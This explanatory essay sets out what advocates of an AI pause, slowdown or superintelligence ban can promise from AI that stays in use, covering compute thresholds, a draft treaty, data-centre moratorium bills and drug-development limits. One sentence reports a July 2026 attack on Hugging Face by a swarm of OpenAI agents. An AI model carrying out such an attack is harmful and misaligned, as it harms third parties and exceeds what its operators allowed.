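# Describing life under an AI pause: what advocates can promise from AI that stays in use

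## What a pause would stop, and why its advocates are asked what comes next

An AI pause is a proposed halt to building artificial intelligence above a stated level, either for a set time or until some condition holds. It targets frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date and the work of building stronger ones. The case for a pause is mostly about time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety research is slow, and that if developers lack the time at each stage to make the next generation of systems safe, both they and humanity will fail.

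Critics then ask what becomes of the cures, cheaper goods and economic growth that many people expect from AI. One possible answer is a specific account, with dates, of how people would live under a pause and which benefits would still reach them. Any such account depends on the technical fact that a halt to making new models need not affect those already in use.

### Making a model and running it

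A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the model is useless until training adjusts them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next piece of a text. A computer compares the prediction with what actually came next and nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This is repeated over trillions of words, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. Later stages reward the model for good answers and finished tasks. The parameters stop changing when training ends.

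Running a finished model is called inference. The computer uses the model's fixed parameters to calculate an answer to a question. These parameters are stored in a file that does not wear out, so anyone with the file, chips and electricity can keep using the model even if no successor ever appears. The model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, but an operator can partly make up for that by supplying newer documents with the question.

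Adapting an existing model falls between building a new one and using one as it is. A hospital might train a model a little further on its own records (fine-tuning), which usually takes a small fraction of the original computation. Or it might leave the parameters unchanged and give the model written instructions, a search tool and access to the appointments system. Heavy further training can make an old model much stronger, so whoever drafts a pause has to decide how much further training counts as building a new model.

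The difference in scale between training and inference is easy to work out. By a common rule of thumb, a model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it handles. Training adds about four more, to work out the corrections. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

- Training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.
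- One answer of a thousand tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations.

The training run takes as many operations as generating 30 billion answers. A compute threshold, which is a legal limit on the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model, could therefore restrict a handful of companies without affecting ordinary users.

### Three kinds of restriction, 2023 to 2026

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They said they did not want to pause AI in general, and proposed that researchers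 spend the time making existing systems more accurate, transparent and safe.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stated that the pause did not extend to "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market", and that a threshold of training computation could define which runs had to stop. The proposal has therefore let existing models stay in use almost from the beginning. The letter promised a long "AI summer" of enjoying what already existed, but described the benefits only in general terms, naming no disease and giving no figure. The laboratories carried on, and two years later Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported that the pause was "largely ignored".

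That Axios report covered the institute's next attempt, in October 2025, which made a different demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 800 people had signed at the launch. The prohibition would have no end date. It would also allow more than a pause at today's level, since a company could keep training stronger models as long as they fell short of superintelligence, though it would be hard to know before training a model whether it would. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures,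 in a remark that Hardin (2026) collected for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

Several of those remarks include a promise of benefits. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted developers to quickly build tools "that help cure diseases and solve practical problems", and thought this didn't require superintelligent machines. Nobody in the collection says which diseases the tools would help cure, or by when.

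People easily confuse the different restrictions, even in reporting on the statement. The institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. Hardin reports that 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe, while Axios gives the same 64% as the share who wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. People would have different AI under those two policies.

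A slowdown, or pacing, limits how fast AI capabilities may rise without halting them. It became the favoured idea inside the industry in the summer of 2026. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build ways to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Hardly anyone expected a company to move first because, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace", which Sloan (2026) cited in *Pacing consensus* as a sign of how far opinion had shifted.

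On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown. His two main reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei distinguished his proposal from a pause, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well on models that weak. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed him, but Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) also quoted investors and entrepreneurs who saw his call as a sales pitch ahead of Anthropic's share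 offering, or as an attempt to have regulators lock in the company's lead.

The US president, Donald Trump, responded at once, telling reporters in Ireland on 13 September that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen, and that he meant to keep the American lead over China, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. The next day, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. The ABC report also noted that share prices slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out, and quoted Altman as saying that pacing would be "well worth this cost". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) interprets Trump as seeing the boom in data centres, chip factories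 and share prices as a personal achievement that a slowdown would throw away.

Trump's position softened over the autumn, though the reviews and task force he announced fall far short of a limit on training. On 29 September he announced an accord with AI company leaders that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October, after meeting those leaders, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to lead it. By 9 November Trump was open to guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to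 guardrails* (2026).

### Despair as a reason to race

Trump's complaint was about China and growth, so describing better hospitals would not have answered it. It might address the concerns of some other people who resist a pause. They accept that advanced AI is dangerous but want it soon anyway, because the world without it looks hopeless to them.

Some supporters of a pause explain this roughly as follows. Stopping AI does nothing about ageing, decaying institutions, spreading autocracy or climate change. People who had counted on superintelligence to solve these problems see a pause as a slow decline with no way out, and a gamble on dangerous technology can seem reasonable by comparison. Out of despair, some of them go to work on making AI more capable, which speeds up the race. They would have less reason to gamble if they had another future to hope for, so advocates of a pause need to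 offer an appealing alternative as well as a warning. These supporters think most existing pictures of a good future don't help, because they are out of date or assume that somebody has already built superintelligence safely.

Proponents of the argument sketch two possible alternatives. In one, people use genetic engineering, drugs and brain–computer interfaces to become clever and wise enough to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, and build superintelligence only afterwards. Proponents admit that nobody knows how much enhancement this would take, and that the amount may be vast. They also recognise that altering the brain alters what decides our values, so enhancement carries a version of the danger it is meant to remove.

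The other sketch leaves out superintelligence for now. People use modest general systems and specialised biological models to pursue longer lives, the end of diseases and the exploration of space. Proponents admit that this arrangement may not last. Chips and software would keep improving below the restricted level, making superintelligence easier to build each year until somebody built it, perhaps by accident. Proponents also concede that a list of inventions is not enough. If institutions are too weak to cooperate against a threat to everyone's life, it is fair to ask how they would deliver a cure for ageing.

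The claim about motives rests on personal impressions of people in the field, not a survey, and it concerns individuals. Companies have more obvious reasons to race, including the hundreds of billions of dollars of investment that Geo News listed as an obstacle to slowing down. The practical advice still holds even if despair is rare, since a voter who merely hopes for a better cancer drug has the same question. Both sketches are far too vague to answer it, because "modest general systems" could mean today's models or stronger ones that a pause would forbid.

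### Four sources of benefit

The benefits people enjoy under a restriction have four possible sources, and the restriction determines which of them remain.

| Source of benefit | Example | Under a pause | Under a slowdown | Under a ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider use of existing models | A clinic starts using a model that other clinics already have | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Further adaptation of existing models | A factory fine-tunes an old model on its repair logs | Yes, up to the stated level | Yes | Yes |
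| New specialised systems | A laboratory trains a better predictor of protein shapes | Yes, below the stated level | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger general models released under limits | A successor model goes on sale after outside testing | Not until the pause ends | Yes, but later | Yes, if short of superintelligence |

Only the top three rows are non-frontier AI. The bottom row causes most of the problems in practice because it contains the most ambitious promises about AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he is writing about frontier AI that keeps advancing, if more slowly. Advocates of a full pause therefore can't use his forecast, though advocates of pacing can use part of it with a later date.

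The other rows also have limits. Wider use depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary life after its invention, which takes money, training and willing staff however good the model is. Specialised systems can still be dangerous. In 2022 researchers showed that a model meant for designing medicines could design new biochemical weapons, an example the Future of Life Institute itself used in defending the 2023 letter. Advocates who promise new drug-discovery systems should also say who may run them.

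### What makes a description concrete

Compare the "AI summer" with this claim, in which the scenario and all the figures are invented:

> By the end of 2030, half of the country's public hospitals use a language model trained before the pause to draft discharge letters, which saves each doctor thirty minutes a day. Hospitals use that time for clinics and see 4% more outpatients than in 2027. Patients go without the help a stronger model might have given in choosing treatments. The health ministry's yearly count of appointments will show whether the increase reached 4%.

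The claim may well be wrong, but a reader can find out where. It gives a date, and it names the source of the benefit as wider use of an existing model, so anyone can check that the proposed restriction would still allow that use. It also lays out the steps from the model to the patient, which exposes the weakest one, since the saved half-hour could just as easily go to other paperwork. A sceptic can use the number to judge whether the gain is worth having. The ministry's count can be used to check the claim later, and because that count already exists, the advocate cannot choose a more favourable measure in 2030.

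Advocates have the most reason to leave out the last element, an admission of the harm a pause would do. Amodei's father died only a few years before a cure for his disease arrived. If a restriction delays a cure by a few years, some families will lose someone in the same way because of it, and critics will bring them up whether or not advocates do.

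## Stating which AI stays in use

Whether a hospital keeps its AI during a pause depends on the legal text. The hospital in the invented claim above needs permission to run a language model, chips to run it on and, if it wants letters in its own style, permission to train the model a little further. The phrase "a pause on frontier AI" doesn't specify whether the hospital would have any of these. The legal text must specify which computations become illegal, and advocates can promise only the benefits that it still allows.

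One of the most detailed attempts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley whose researchers think superintelligence could wipe out humanity if anyone builds it soon. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, which the United States and China would lead. They describe its numbers as best guesses and accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. The draft is still precise enough to show anyone describing a paused world which promises would fail.

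### What one draft treaty allows

The treaty sorts training runs by the number of operations (FLOP) they use. Anyone may train anything with up to 10²² FLOP. A developer planning a larger run must declare it beforehand, show officials the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty bans new training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit for further training of a finished model is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, and applies to every model that predates the treaty.

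| Operations used | Training a new model | Training an existing model further |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | With inspectors' approval | With inspectors' approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | With inspectors' approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

None of these limits applies to running a model. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the existing versions of services such as ChatGPT. Many other models would stay in use whatever governments wanted. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had put many of them online for anyone to download. Governments couldn't retrieve the downloaded copies, but they could stop people from retraining them heavily, because that takes a lot of chips. The 10²³ FLOP ceiling is meant to prevent such retraining.

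The rules on chips affect users more directly. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared building, open to inspection, within 120 days. A hospital with two servers of eight H100s each could keep them in its basement. A third server would put it over the limit. The hospital would still own the machines, but it might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

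Inspectors then have to verify that the chips are running old models and not training new ones. If they cannot, the owner must switch the chips off. Inspectors could also hinder training by slowing the connections between chips, because training moves far more data between them than inference does. Scher and colleagues expect that verification would at first need people on site continuously, and they cite an estimate that developing tamper-resistant controls inside the chips would take two to five years. An advocate who promises uninterrupted service from the first day is therefore assuming that enough trained inspectors will be available by then.

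The treaty's governing council could also cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces old chips and allows "modest expansion for approved applications". Putting an existing model into every clinic in a country takes more chips than putting it into a few, so the cap could limit how widely a legal model is used. There is a separate dispute over whether factories could get enough chips for robots.

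The scheme also restricts research, since better methods would let developers build stronger models within the same limits. The restrictions cover improved ways of training general-purpose systems, ways of spreading a training run over scattered computers, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and robots for specific tasks, is "permitted and encouraged". But training above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so a biologist with a new method for training a model that large would first have to get the method onto the list.

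The treaty's technical body can also grant exemptions, and candidates include medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An exempted project might exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. But either the United States or China could veto any exemption, so advocates can say only that one is possible. The benefits also would not reach everyone, because countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips. They could still rent time on chips elsewhere unless treaty members decided to stop that too.

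### Working out where a model falls

Anyone can check roughly which row of the table a model belongs in by using the rule of thumb for training given earlier:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the sum of the two operations for handling a token, a multiplication and an addition, and the four that training adds. Those four come from working backwards from the error in the prediction. The computer calculates how the error depends on the results inside the model, and separately how it depends on the parameters. Each calculation takes about as many operations as handling the token.

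A text that the model reads twice counts twice. If a model uses only part of its parameters for each token, only that part counts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ in Scher and colleagues' paper. The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long text, so its estimate is somewhat low for models that read very long inputs.

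Take a fairly small new model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP

This is about four times the level at which monitoring begins and one twenty-fourth of the level at which the ban begins. A university could train the model if the inspectors agreed, but starting without their approval would be a violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s running efficiently take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, so this run would take about a month on machines that the university could lawfully keep in its own building.

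Adapting the finished model takes far less computation. If a hospital trains it further on 100 million tokens of its own letters, the same formula gives 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the monitoring level, so ordinary fine-tuning is one of the safest things an advocate can promise under this treaty.

New specialised systems are less certain to stay in use. In 2025, the Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Biologists use it to predict which mutations are harmful, among other things. It comes in two main sizes, and each training token is one letter of DNA.

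| Version of Evo 2 | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | If it were a new model under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Larger | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned unless exempted |

Biologists could keep using both versions of Evo 2, because both already exist. They could not train a successor to the larger one without an exemption, even though it generates DNA sequences and cannot hold a conversation. "Specialised systems stay legal" is therefore too strong a claim at a threshold of 10²⁴. It would hold for Evo 2 at 10²⁵, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) says regulatory proposals often use as a starting figure.

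A limit could also be based on what a model can do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a stated level of capability. Their longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* propose their own limits. A capability limit would allow a large model that only handles DNA. Scher and colleagues would also prefer a capability limit, but they settled for counting operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

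### Where counting operations is not enough

Some of the most useful biology models could also help someone make a weapon, and their size is a poor guide to the danger. Because of this risk, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. Anyone who has downloaded the larger version could try to train it on those viruses. Training it on a billion letters of viral DNA would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The result might not be dangerous, but the training would be far too small to require permission under the treaty, so no inspector would check it.

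This gap is not surprising, because Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty to prevent superintelligence. The treaty's technical body could test a model for dangerous abilities only if its training was large enough to require declaration. Advocates who promise new drug-discovery systems therefore need a second rule besides the training threshold, perhaps a licence to run the riskiest models or checks by companies that make DNA to order. Either rule would reduce the benefit. For example, a small laboratory without a licence would have to go without the model or ask a larger laboratory to run it.

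Retraining is difficult for a different reason. A factory might train an old model on repair logs so that it knows more about pumps. If the factory also rewards the model for correctly solving thousands of hard fault-finding problems, the model may get better at planning and reasoning in general, which the treaty is supposed to prevent. The count of operations would look the same for both kinds of training.

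The 10²³ ceiling limits how far this can go. It is about a fortieth of the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that went into DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Scher and colleagues worry that a new method could get much more out of the same amount of fine-tuning, possibly with little warning. The ceiling applies to each training run, so a final text would have to specify whether ten runs on one model count as one. Written instructions and search tools involve no training, so the limits don't cover them. If such instructions or tools made old models much stronger, the technical body could tighten the thresholds for everyone.

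Efficiency research is probably the hardest case, because the same discovery can reduce the computation needed both to use AI and to build it. Processing text accounts for two of the six operations in the training formula. A technique that halves the computation for that step therefore halves the computation needed for an answer and cuts the total for training by a sixth, even if the backward calculations stay the same. The saving in training can be larger when developers have a model attempt tasks repeatedly, since much of the computation then goes into generating the attempts.

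Hospitals and factories would want techniques that make existing AI cheaper to run. The treaty's article on research mentions methods that greatly reduce the computation needed to develop general-purpose systems, and the commentary also includes better methods for inference. A company with an idea for running an old model at half the price could not tell from the draft whether the work was allowed. Anyone who promises that existing AI will keep getting cheaper is relying on research that the treaty might forbid.

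Allowing the research has a drawback too, because it might lead to limits on biology models. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. A model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over two years at the slowest of these rates, or in about seven months at the fastest. Models that a fixed threshold was meant to stop would soon fall below it, so regulators would have to lower the threshold. If they lowered it to 10²³, even the smaller version of Evo 2 would be on the borderline.

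Advocates therefore have to choose between falling prices for existing general models and lasting room for new specialised ones, unless regulators can exempt the specialised models. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold, using broad tests of what models can do with a given amount of training. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold overnight for security reasons, which might leave a university unable to finish an approved project it was halfway through. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

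### When the restriction begins

All these rules are more lenient toward models that already exist on the starting date than toward new ones. A pause in March 2023 would have left people with GPT-4 and weaker models. A treaty in August 2025 would have left them with DeepSeek-R1, which took four times as much computation to train as the treaty would allow for a new model. Each month of delay adds stronger models, so an advocate who assumes a later start can promise more. New models trained below the threshold would also be better after a later start, because methods and data would have improved in the meantime.

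Permission to keep running existing models depends on a judgement that they are safe enough. Barnett says people may keep using existing systems because those systems are not catastrophically dangerous. He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help someone build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either.

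If a developer trains a model like that before the restriction begins, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Barnett says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single group of a few chips can run it. Inspectors would then have to watch small computer rooms as well as large data centres. They might have to check for forbidden tasks, such as work on biological weapons, or make sure that the chips run only approved models. Even if the developer deleted the model, it could never prove to a rival government that no copy remained. The largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

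Waiting can therefore increase what people may freely use for a while and then reduce it. The turning point may already be close. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. In September 2026, one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting a slowdown was that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors. If he is right, the strongest models of late 2026 may fall under Barnett's definition, and an advocate cannot assume that every clinic could keep using them without supervision.

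A careful advocate would name the model a description relies on, or at least give its date, and consider whether an older one could do the job. Drafting a discharge letter probably doesn't need the strongest model available. It also matters who holds the model, because a hospital that rents one depends on a company continuing to offer it, while a hospital that has downloaded its own copy does not. Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow the company to keep offering the model but wouldn't require it to.

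### Limits on data centres

Much of the political support for an AI moratorium in the United States is for a halt to building data centres, which would affect users quite differently. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. The bill would stop companies from building new AI data centres and from upgrading existing ones. Its sponsors called this a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" (Office of Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

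The bill covers sites for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale, so a new building used only to run old models for hospitals would be illegal. Existing sites could keep operating, and because the bill sets no limit on training, their owners could use them to train models as powerful as the hardware allowed.

An imaginary company has 100,000 chips. It uses 60,000 to train new models and 40,000 to answer users' questions. A ban on large training runs would free most of the 60,000, and the company could then answer more than twice as many questions without buying more chips. A ban on building would leave it with 100,000 chips to divide as it liked. If it were racing a competitor, it might well use more of them for training and charge users more for the rest.

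Users would have some relief under the Senate bill because it doesn't restrict research, and more efficient methods could let the same chips do more work. But AI chips typically last only a few years, and the bill doesn't define "upgrading". If replacing a worn-out chip with a newer type counts as an upgrade, the capacity to run existing models would shrink over time. The bill would also forbid exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws, so clinics there might face the shortage too.

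It is unclear how much a halt to building would slow frontier AI. One forecaster tested this in a model of AI progress in which, by default, AI takes over programming in 2030. Stopping the growth of computing power at the start of 2027 moved that date to 2039, but stopping it at the start of 2029 delayed it by only about a year, because the chips installed by then could supply most of the computing power needed. A late moratorium might mainly restrict the use of AI while its development continues.

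The idea of a national moratorium on data centers gained support after the midterm elections of November 2026. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican senator, called for one in response to his party's losses. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of Democrats did the same within days. Both articles emphasize electricity bills and environmental damage. Advocates of a limit on training may welcome these allies, but they cannot make all the same promises under a moratorium on building. "Every clinic will have a language model by 2030" is plausible if training stops and its chips become free for other work. If building stops instead, advocates have to explain where the chips for all those clinics would come from.

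### When the restriction ends

Anyone who describes life in 2040 has to decide whether the restriction will still be in force by then. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months, which is too short to affect most benefits much. Scher and colleagues' treaty has no end date, and they think it might have to last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include several years of proven success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

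The moratorium in the Senate bill on data centres would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of demands and expressly ended it. The demands include federal approval of AI products before release and protection against job losses and higher electricity bills. A later bill from Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

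Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment. None of them defines a success condition that would end the treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke therefore separates a relaxation condition, which raises the limit on computation by a step, from a termination condition, which removes the restriction for good.

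Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the member countries could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke admits that a fixed date, though easy to verify, gives little indication of whether the danger has passed. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could also spend the five years preparing to build much larger models as soon as it did.

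Advocates can promise very different things about 2040 under the two schemes. If both began in 2027, Finke's limit could rise in 2032, or lapse by 2034 if the countries never agreed on conditions. Someone born in 2027 might grow up with models much stronger than today's, so an advocate could fairly describe some benefits as delayed rather than lost. Scher and colleagues' treaty might still be in force in 2040. General-purpose AI would then consist largely of models from 2027 or earlier, along with whatever people had learned to do with them, and an advocate would have to attribute all of that world's gains from AI to diffusion and specialised systems.

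The pause's expected end date also affects whether people adopt the AI that stays in use. Suppose a hospital needs three years to connect an old model to its records and retrain its staff. That effort is easier to justify if the model will be the best available for twenty years than if a far better one may go on sale in five. Some users might therefore wait out a short pause, so it could produce fewer benefits while it lasted than a long pause would over the same years.

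Even a treaty with no end date may not last. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had none, in 1972, and the United States withdrew in 2002. Finke would let a country leave an AI agreement in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months' notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips. Its hospitals would then lose most of their capacity to run even the old models, and would have only their own small machines and whatever computing they could rent from abroad.

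## Stating what patients would still gain

AI affects patients when researchers use it to develop medicines and when clinicians use it to find and treat disease. A pause would change the supply of new medicines only after some years, because molecules that exist today must go through long tests whatever happens to AI. It would change clinical software much sooner, because a hospital can install a better diagnostic model within months of its release. Advocates therefore need to give different dates for what they promise about drugs and about care.

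### From a target to a prescription

Science writer Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen, who has run medical research grants at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, present a podcast on medical innovation. Their *Will AI solve medicine?* goes through the places where a new treatment can get stuck: drug discovery, animal models, efficacy, safety, manufacturing and healthcare, research funding, and trust and ambition. They ask where AI could speed things up and where biology, data and economics would still limit it. So far AI has done most for discovery, the first of these.

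Drug discovery begins with a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that a drug could act on to change the course of a disease. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released the shapes that its AlphaFold model predicted for every protein in the human body. Biologists had needed about fifty years to work out half of them by hand, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. AlphaFold worked so well because biologists already had a large, clean collection of known shapes to train it on, and could check its predictions by experiment. Nobody has a comparable collection for cancer, which is more than 200 different diseases. A protein's shape also doesn't show whether blocking it would help a patient. Researchers can propose targets faster with AI, but they may not learn that they chose the wrong one until years later, when the drug doesn't help the people taking it.

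The next step is to design a molecule that acts on the target. In 2025 the company Adaptyv Bio ran a competition to design proteins that bind to a protein of the Nipah virus. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that 99 of the 1,026 designs tested bound to the target. Mosaic, a method that combines several tools with expert tuning, produced nine designs, of which eight bound. Older methods often sift through millions of molecules to find a few that bind, so a success rate of even one in ten saves a great deal of laboratory work. One speaker in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* calls a saving on that scale transformative, and adds that the new tools can design molecules for receptors that older methods struggle with. But none of the designs tested in the competition neutralised the virus, so they are still a long way from being medicines.

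Size matters less for these biology models than for chatbots. GPN-Star, which has 200 million parameters, outperformed the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 at several tasks that involve predicting mutations' effects. Several models larger than AlphaFold 3 have failed to clearly beat it at predicting how a possible drug binds to a protein. Stanford HAI concludes that such models are limited more by data than by size. That makes it easier to promise new biology models under a compute threshold. Training a 200-million-parameter model on as much DNA as Evo 2 would take about 1.1 × 10²² operations, a two-hundredth of what Evo 2 took. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the run would need inspectors' approval but not an exemption.

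Researchers then test the molecule on cells and in animals. AI can suggest which experiments to run and help process the results, but mice still need time to breed and tumours to grow. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't repeat the measurement on the same cell. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research, which demands many small decisions based on faint signals. Several groups are building "virtual cells", models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug, but researchers still have to confirm the predictions in the laboratory. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that experiments must become easier and faster before AI can speed up biology much.

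Human trials come next, and most drugs fail in them. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives these typical figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator:

| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
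| 3 | Is it better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25% to 30% |

If 100 drugs enter phase 1, 70 pass it, 23 pass phase 2, and six or seven pass phase 3. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* puts the success rate slightly higher, at about 10 percent. Safer molecules alone would not raise the rate much, because even if all 100 drugs passed phase 1, only eight to ten would pass phase 3. Most of the possible improvement is in phase 2, where researchers find out whether they chose the right target, and AI has the most trouble answering that question from existing data.

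A higher chance of success also does not make a trial shorter. If doctors want to know whether patients stay free of cancer for five years, they have to wait five years. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, raised this objection after Amodei called for regulators to move faster on drugs developed with AI. A trial could end sooner if a blood test or scan reliably stood in for survival, and AI might help find such substitutes. But the AI would need training data from human trials that run at today's pace.

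AI may also help researchers choose the right patients for drug trials. The University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer's medicines* (2025) reports that researchers reanalysed a failed Alzheimer's trial and found that the drug had slowed decline by 46% among early-stage patients who their model predicted would worsen slowly. Reanalysing a failed trial can turn up such a group by chance, so researchers would have to confirm the result in a new trial on similar patients. They could run that trial with a model they already have.

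After phase 3 the company applies for approval, and an ordinary FDA review takes about a year. Someone then has to pay for the drug. In *f cancer*, Marcus quotes a writer named Javorsky, who points out that new antibiotics make little money because doctors must use them sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant. A company may also drop an effective drug because its patent is about to expire or because too few people have the disease. An advocate who promises new antibiotics from specialised AI should therefore say who will buy them. For example, a government could promise a fixed yearly payment for access to a new antibiotic, with or without a pause.

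### What AI-designed drugs have achieved so far

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the agency should decide in early 2027. AIAIAI.FYI explains that people dispute whether it counts because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. There is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do before a drug is "AI-discovered". If an advocate promises "AI-designed drugs by 2028" and only zasocitinib is approved by then, people could disagree about whether the promise was kept.

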